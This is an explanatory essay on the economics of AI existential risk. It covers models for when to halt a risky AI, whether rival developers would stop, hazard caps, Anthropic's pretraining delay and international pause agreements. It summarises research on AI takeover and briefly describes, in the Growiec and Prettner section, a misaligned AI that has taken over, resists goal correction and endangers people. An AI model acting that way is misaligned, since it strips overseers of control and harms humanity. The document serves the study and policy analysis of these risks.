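Under logarithmic utility, the value of the halted world is W(c) = v(c)/ρ + g₀/ρ², where the second term is the value of future growth. Since c·W′(c) is 1/ρ, the rule becomes

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

With 10% growth under AI, a 1% hazard, 2% outside growth and a 2% discount rate, the right-hand side is 8 − 1 = 7. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises by one with every ten years of AI growth, so the best run is ten years instead of forty. Of this thirty-year reduction, twenty years come from the smaller boost to growth and ten from the greater value of what extinction would destroy.

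With γ = 2, the run disappears. The value of the halted world is

W(c) = 7/ρ − 1/(c·(ρ + g₀)),

which is 325 at today's consumption. The first year of running the AI adds 0.08 × 25 = 2 to that value and risks losing 0.01 × 325 = 3.25. Without outside growth, the gain would be 5 and the loss 3. Most of the change is on the gain side. People in later decades will be rich anyway, and with γ = 2 a rich person gets little from being richer still. A 4.5-year run would now lower expected welfare by about 2%.

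The result is sensitive to the outside growth rate, as the table shows for a 1% hazard and a 2% discount rate.

| Outside growth | Best run, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5% | 33 years | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 25 years | none |
| 1.75% | 14 years | none |
| 2% | 10 years | none |
| 3% | none | none |

Growiec and Prettner assume 1.75% growth in a world where AI does not take over. They add that ageing populations, harder research and the cost of cutting carbon emissions could lower that rate, while ordinary AI tools could raise it. Someone who expects stagnation without advanced AI has a much stronger reason to run it than someone who expects growth to continue at the rate of the last 150 years.

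Outside growth also makes the decision whether to start depend on the curvature of utility, γ. In the base model, the highest hazard worth starting at is 1.67% for every γ. With 2% outside growth and a 2% discount rate, it is 1.14% for γ = 1, 0.62% for γ = 2 and 0.42% for γ = 3.

### Why patience now matters

One year of 10% growth raises living standards as much as five years at 2%, so each year of running the AI puts the world four years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A ten-year run puts it forty years ahead. People gain only this head start, because they would have reached the same living standards later without the AI. Extinction would take away the whole future, so the more weight the planner gives to distant centuries, the worse running the AI looks.

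Under logarithmic utility, the best run is therefore zero years at a 1% discount rate, ten at 2%, fifteen at 4% and sixteen at 5%. It never exceeds twenty years, however impatient the planner is. With γ = 2, the planner starts the AI only if the discount rate is above 7%.

Houlden solved the same problem by computer and found that 2% outside growth cuts one run from 37 years to 15. He used γ = 1.01 to avoid writing a separate formula for logarithmic utility. With that value, 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the original rule gives exactly his 37 years. His 15 years fits a discount rate of 5%, at which the new rule gives 14.7 years. At a discount rate of 2%, the new rule gives 8.7 years, close to the ten years for purely logarithmic utility. His 15-year run therefore seems to be longer than the ten-year one because his planner is less patient.

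He also found that outside growth matters less if the AI is very productive, because it reduces the gain from running the AI by only two percentage points out of thirty. At 30% growth and a 5% discount rate, the logarithmic run falls only from 80 years to 72, and the γ = 2 run from 5 years to 3.6.

### If danger remains after the halt

Suppose a hazard r remains after the halt, and leave out outside growth for the moment. The halted world might end in any year, so its value falls to u(c)/(ρ + r). Running the AI for another year now adds only δ − r to the danger, because people would face r either way. The stopping rule becomes

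v(c*) = g/(δ − r).

If half of a 1% hazard survives the halt, it is best to run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 with γ = 2, and for 140 years instead of 40 with logarithmic utility. The best run lengths are the same if the AI instead makes the population grow by 0.5% a year. When the hazard persists, however, the run lengthens because stopping is less useful, and humanity is worse off than if the halt had removed all of the hazard.

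If halting removes none of the danger, r equals δ and stopping is never worthwhile, because people would give up the growth from AI and still face the whole risk.

The hazard r must include only danger that the halt was supposed to end. Other dangers, such as asteroids, exist whether or not the AI runs, so they cancel out of the comparison. A constant background hazard only adds to the discount rate, so it changes nothing in the base model. With outside growth, however, a background hazard of 0.1% lengthens the ten-year logarithmic run by about six months.

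An AI that protected people from those other dangers would be worth running for longer. It might design vaccines or help enforce nuclear disarmament. But Growiec and Prettner note that it could also design pathogens, and they think the danger from a misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than any background danger it could remove.

How long the remaining danger lasts matters as much as its size. At a 2% discount rate, the γ = 2 run would last 5.3 years instead of 11 if the 0.5% hazard faded by 10% a year after the halt. A planner who expects people to track down the remaining copies of the AI within a decade or two should therefore stop at nearly the same point as in the base model.

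The next table combines lasting danger with outside growth, for a 1% hazard and a 2% discount rate.

| Outside growth | Hazard after the halt | Best run, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 2% | 0% | 10 years | none |
| 0% | 0.5% | 140 years | 11 years |
| 2% | 0.5% | 92 years | 3 years |

With 2% outside growth, the γ = 2 planner starts the AI only if about a third of the danger would outlast the halt. This calculation applies only if the lasting danger already exists, perhaps because someone has built the AI. If switching the AI on creates that danger, the planner could avoid it by never starting, so the planner has to compare the whole run with a world that never had the danger. With γ = 2, no outside growth and a 2% discount rate, a permanent 0.5% hazard would reduce the future's value by a fifth, far more than a short run could gain.

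### Danger from having a technology and danger from advancing it

Whether danger continues after a halt depends on how much of it is state hazard, which lasts as long as a situation does, and how much is step hazard, which comes from making a change. A country faces state hazard every year it keeps nuclear weapons, while a laboratory faces step hazard when it first switches on a new kind of AI.

If all the danger comes from steps, faster growth does not change total risk. Suppose the AI produces 20% growth instead of 10%. It takes the same steps in half the time, so the hazard doubles from 1% to 2% a year. The ratio of growth to hazard is still 10, so the planner stops at the same level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, the AI runs for 20 years instead of 40, and total risk stays at 33%. With γ = 2, it runs for 2.3 years instead of 4.5, and total risk stays at 4.4%.

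This neutrality holds only if there is no growth without AI. If the economy can also grow safely at 2% without AI, running a faster AI gives up less of that safe growth for each step forward. The logarithmic planner then runs the 20% AI for ten years, the same time as the 10% AI, and accepts a total risk of 18% instead of 9.5%.

If the danger comes from time spent running the AI, doubling the growth rate leaves the hazard at 1% a year. People can then become 57% richer in 2.3 years at a total risk of 2.2%. But because the ratio of growth to hazard is now 20, the γ = 2 planner keeps running the AI until consumption triples, which takes 5.5 years and raises the total risk to 5.3%.

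State hazard can also come from technology that people already have and won't give up. Halting further development then removes none of that hazard, and may keep the world at a dangerous level of technology for longer.

### The case that faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build an argument for speed on this kind of state hazard. They let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the probability of surviving forever is exp(−X). If s(A) is the speed at which the world passes level A, the time spent near that level is proportional to 1/s(A), so

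X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA.

Faster progress makes s larger and X smaller. For example, suppose the world needs forty years of technological progress to reach safety and faces a hazard of 0.5% a year until then. The total risk is 18%. At twice the speed, reaching safety takes twenty years and the total risk is 9.5%. The hazard may rise sooner, so faster progress can look reckless to the people living through it even while it improves their overall chances.

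If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and extinction is certain at any ordinary speed of growth, so speeding up can't make survival less likely. Stopping can make it less likely, because a world that stays at one level forever faces the same positive hazard every year and eventually goes extinct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

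Faster growth brings the safe future closer only if it moves the world permanently ahead. If a boom is followed by a slump, the world reaches riskier technology for a while and then falls back, no closer to safety. So if people lose the AI's gains when they halt it, running it has no benefit of this kind.

So far the argument has assumed that technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect this. In their second model, people can consume everything their technology allows or give up part of it for safety. If they keep a fraction x, consumption is A·x and the hazard is

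δ = k·A^α·x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. They assume that β is larger than both α and 1. While people are poor, x is 1 and the hazard rises as technology advances. Once they are rich enough, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so x begins to fall. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually declines at a yearly rate of

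g·(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality. In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and in the long run falls by 0.4% of its level a year. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. People sacrifice more and more of their potential consumption, and the share they keep halves about every 58 years, although consumption still grows by 0.8% a year.

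By the same reasoning, extinction is certain even under the best policy when γ is 1 or below, because the planner never becomes cautious enough and the hazard falls too slowly. This includes the planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), who would run the AI the longest in Jones's model.

### How much risk the argument can justify

In the simulation, a sudden jump ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. An AI that speeds up progress therefore improves humanity's chances only if it adds less risk than it avoids. If it multiplies the speed of progress by m, each year of running it saves m − 1 years at the current level of danger. Jones's AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, so m is 5. With a state hazard of 0.1% a year, running it for a year avoids 4 × 0.1% = 0.4% of cumulative risk. If the AI itself adds 1% in that year, total risk rises.

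The AI would break even only if the existing state hazard were at least 0.25% a year or the AI's own hazard were below 0.4%. The case for fast progress in general therefore doesn't automatically apply to a technology that brings a large new danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also analyze that kind of danger, which they call "transition risk". They read Jones's model as the neutral case, in which the same advance carries the same danger at any speed. More generally, let the step hazard be proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time, so cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress is therefore safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1. ζ might be above 1 if faster progress leaves people less time to learn from each experiment before starting the next.

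Safety policy can change this. Once people are making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, that limit is 5 for γ = 1.5 and 2 for γ = 3. But this result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. The model is, in the paper's words, "in no sense a thorough study" of such risks.

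In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, and argue that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, the safest rate is finite if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, but still above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

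To see how high the safest growth rate might be, suppose step hazard rises with the square of the growth rate and is 1% a year at 10% growth. If the state hazard is s and the growth rate is g, the cumulative risk of a given advance is proportional to (s + g²)/g, which is lowest when g = √s. The safest growth rate is then 3.2% for a state hazard of 0.1% and 7.1% for 0.5%, and it reaches 10% only when the state hazard is also 1%. On these numbers, someone who cares only about survival would want progress somewhat faster than today's, but far slower than with Jones's AI.

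### Objections to speeding up

Jones's planner can stop for good and never take the later steps, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly compare speeds along a path that the world follows to the end. If the later steps are the dangerous ones and the present is nearly safe, never taking them may be better than taking them quickly.

A reader makes a similar point in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspecting that Aschenbrenner's argument that "it is stagnation that is risky" fails if the peak of danger is high enough. A high peak weakens the case for crossing at all, though not the case for crossing quickly once people have decided to cross. Suppose people can stay where they are, at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or cross to perfect safety with a 50% chance of dying on the way. At a 2% discount rate, staying preserves 95% of the value of a perfectly safe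 future, while crossing preserves an expected 50%, so they should stay. Leaving aside any change in consumption, they should cross only if the discount rate is below 0.1%.

In the earlier calculation with outside growth, patient planners were the most reluctant to run the AI because the world after a halt was safe. If a lasting hazard remains after the halt, patient planners instead have the most to gain from escaping it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (slides, January 2025) remark that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

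The argument also assumes that everything speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that shrinks with calendar time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly and extinction is certain. This could describe AI that advances quickly while laws and institutions adapt at their old pace. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, the counterexample doesn't apply.

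Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends sensibly on safety. They acknowledge that policy failures could reduce or reverse the result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. A commenter in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubts that a lack of wealth is the main obstacle to safety, because countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are.

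Even if all the assumptions hold, the model doesn't support leaving AI unregulated. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies adopt stricter rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### When wealth itself raises the danger

Growiec and Prettner assume a similar link between consumption and danger but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, because in their scenario nobody spends the new wealth on safety. An AI has taken over, and people can't correct its goals. It keeps expanding the economy without recognising that the side effects endanger people. These side effects might include pollution, a greater chance of catastrophic war, or a gradual loss of human purpose. If the AI could still correct its goals, Growiec and Prettner would expect the hazard to rise and then fall, as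 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Without that correction, the hazard keeps rising. If it starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, humanity lasts 125 years on average at 10% growth and 72 years at 30%.

With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should "never" develop such an AI, though in a note to their table they make an exception if the link between consumption and danger is extremely close to zero. With logarithmic utility, their planner accepts a surprisingly high hazard, which the figures imply is about 0.9% a year at the start and rises to 2.2% after fifty years.

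Another version of the model has a hazard that rises with consumption towards a ceiling. For γ = 1.5, the highest acceptable ceiling is about 0.009% a year. But with the implied value for today's consumption, the hazard starts at 90% of the ceiling, so it is nearly constant, and people can never switch it off. With Jones's much lower value of life, the planner accepts a constant hazard of up to 0.54%. If people can also halt the AI whenever they like, the planner will start it at a hazard of up to 3.4%.

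A rising hazard still matters to a planner who can halt. The stopping rule becomes v(c*) = g/δ(c*), so the ratio of growth to hazard falls while the value of life rises. Jones's base model has 10% growth with AI and none without it. If the hazard starts at 1% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every ten years of running, instead of staying at 1%, the optimal run with logarithmic utility falls from 40 years to 14, and its total risk from 33% to 15%. With γ = 2, the run falls only from 4.5 years to 3.7, because it ends before the hazard has risen much.

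## Whether rival developers would stop

Jones's planner decides for everyone, so it stops the AI as soon as stopping is worthwhile. Real developers compete, and one that stops alone may lose its market without making anyone safer. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop might carry on.

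### Two firms and one danger

In this model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep using it and earning profits safely.

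A firm would take too much risk even without competitors, because it would lose only its profits in a disaster. It stops when one more year would raise its profits by the same percentage as the hazard. Jones's planner follows the same rule with utility in place of profit, stopping when g/v equals δ, where g is the growth rate of consumption, v is the value of a year of life and δ is the hazard. The firm in effect sets v to 1. If profits and consumption both grow by 10% a year, the firm continues at any hazard below 10%, while a planner with a v of 6 won't start if the hazard is above 1.67%.

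Competition adds a second reason to continue, because a firm that gets ahead also takes customers from its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows by 30% a year with the firm's own technology, and the share depends on who is ahead. When the firms are level, pulling ahead raises a firm's share by 50% a year, so continuing seems to raise its profits by 80% a year. But if both firms continue, neither gains any share, and profits rise by only 30% a year.

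The hazard in this example starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, though the time unit is arbitrary. The table shows possible stopping points and the total risk at each, calculated from the model.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard at the stop | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 30% | 22% |
| Lower bound under competition | 1.9 | 43% | 44% |
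| Upper bound under competition | 3.5 | 80% | 78% |

The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced beyond its starting point. In the model, competition never makes a firm stop sooner, because a stronger rival can only increase the percentage gain from continuing. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it kept believing that its rival was about to stop, so that every further step would win customers. With these numbers, if one firm is expected to stop first, both continue to the upper bound and stop there together.

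Rival firms do stop at the upper bound, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping, knowing that the other will follow. Before that point, one firm's stopping doesn't end the race, because its rival prefers to continue alone for a while and take the lead.

How much competition matters depends on what the firms compete over. In another example, they use better technology to cut production costs. The two bounds are then close together, at total risks of 23% and 25%, although the firms would be best off collectively if they stopped immediately. The firms' interests don't match society's in either example. If consumption grew by 30% a year and v were 6, a planner would stop at a hazard of 5%, and so would never start a technology whose hazard begins at 20%.

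### When a stop is hard to see

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Here, each firm keeps racing because it expects the other to.

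Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that have already reached the point where both would prefer to stop. Developing its own technology raises a firm's profits by 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers them by 25% a year. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, so disaster comes after one year on average, and firms discount profits at 10% a year. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of current profits, compared with 10 years if both stop.

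The gap is so large that firms need to see very little of what their rivals do. Racing forever is self-enforcing only if a rival takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that a firm has stopped. At 15 years, a firm that stops has about a 6% chance of being noticed before disaster strikes, which is enough to make stopping as good as racing. A higher hazard makes cooperation easier still, because it lowers the value of racing.

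When detection is faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may continue past the upper bound because each would like the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

### When firms distrust each other

Secrecy is much more dangerous when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In the last version of the model, each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that keeps racing no matter what, and neither firm knows which type the other is.

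With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below about 9%, no firm stops in any equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might all stop immediately or all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At 50%, that chance is at most 4.4%.

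These thresholds are low, but meeting them doesn't make the world safe, because trust makes only the rational firms willing to stop. If each of the two firms really has a 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, and one is enough to cause disaster.

A modest improvement in monitoring can also destroy an agreement to stop that a large improvement would support. Suppose each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. If news of one firm's stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the other, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it is below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first.

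Nobody has measured the profits, hazards or suspicions needed to place real laboratories on this scale. The model also lets firms reduce danger only by stopping, not by doing safety research or slowing down.

### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Gan focuses on safety research and treats competition as a time limit. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. A regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than twelve months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted.

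Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of all later models. The hazard is

[h(F) + k(F)·F′]·exp(−S),

where F is the AI's capability and F′ the speed at which it rises. The first term is state hazard and the second step hazard, and each extra 0.69 of S halves both.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Computing power doubles every six months. At first, half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety and the rest to customers.

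The cap on the hazard is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, use of the final model alone would create a hazard 57 times the cap, so the hazard has to halve almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of allowed delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

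Gan's solution is for the laboratory to spend the first year putting all its computing power into safety, while its AI is still fairly weak and waiting adds little danger. It then repeats the original 18 months of development. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

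Customers get no service for the 30 months, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is known to be as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation are enough and the loss falls to 4.1%. In either case, a company that did this alone would turn customers away while its competitors served them. Gan assumes the laboratory obeys the rule and does not model the rival's decisions.

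It is sometimes better to delay a pause. If the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by the end, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month nine. But in the basic scenario, a pause that keeps safety research at its usual level increases the risk if it begins after about month 16, because by then the AI is too dangerous to keep running while people study it. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan to pause late, unless the burst of safety progress he expects happens.

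All these numbers are forecasters' judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75%, the 18 months and the year's lead from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offers the figures "for the sake of example". Gan uses the same example to set the productivity of safety research, choosing a value at which a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. At that value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

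Other estimates of the risk range from 5% to 25%. Reducing the hazard and the cap by the same proportion doesn't change how productive safety research has to be. The result depends more on whether early lessons still apply to later AI. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy exceeds the cap even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

Even if developers keep the cap, the AI may not be worth running. If losing control is as bad as extinction, Jones's planner with γ = 2 and v = 6 would accept an 8% risk only if consumption at least doubled. With γ = 3, the highest risk the planner would accept, even for unlimited consumption, is slightly below 8%.

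### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic tried slowing down alone, on a small scale, in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its goals match its developers' intentions. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary.

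Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued.

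The difference between six weeks and two or three days matters if the purpose is to gain time for safety research. At Gan's assumed productivity, six extra weeks of ordinary safety work would reduce later hazard by about 11%, and three extra days by less than 1%. But Anthropic's main aims were security and alignment, and it could make progress on both without delaying dangerous capabilities, so the two or three days don't measure how much safer the delay made the model.

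Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, and thinks it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting slows researchers little because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing would bring.

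Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a rival with the first reader's doubts hasn't yet seen Anthropic stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. They think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress,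 but Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If it does take many years, no American company or government can gain enough time by slowing down alone.

### What a real halt would need

In Jones's model, a halt takes effect everywhere at once. In a race, the most advanced developer still running determines the level of danger, so a halt has to cover every developer that could take the lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by employees of AI companies, says that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

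The halt also has to cover everything that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project considers ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. That would stop them from training frontier models, but their staff could still find more efficient methods, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The group proposes placing auditors with extensive access inside each company to check how it uses its computers.

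A halt also has to last, and hardware makes this harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader halts alone, the follower needs about a year to catch up, because at first about four-fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader. If both pause, each must be able to detect secret development by the other and respond before it is too late. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years.

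In Gan's example, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 19, and deterring a secret advance then costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is already below the 6.9-month threshold. These dates are only illustrative because each country's gains from cooperating are assumed. Still, an agreement that lets computing power keep growing may not last two years, whereas Jones's planner halts forever.

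Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart. If firms can restart, there is no guarantee that both will stop by the upper bound. The threat of restarting might deter a rival from cheating on an early stop, but it might also keep the race going.

Finally, whether the firms stop depends on whether stopping removes the danger. If the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop, they have no reason to stop once it is no longer rising, even if it is severe. Jones's planner likewise keeps going when stopping removes none of the danger. Firms that already face a high permanent risk may even race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.
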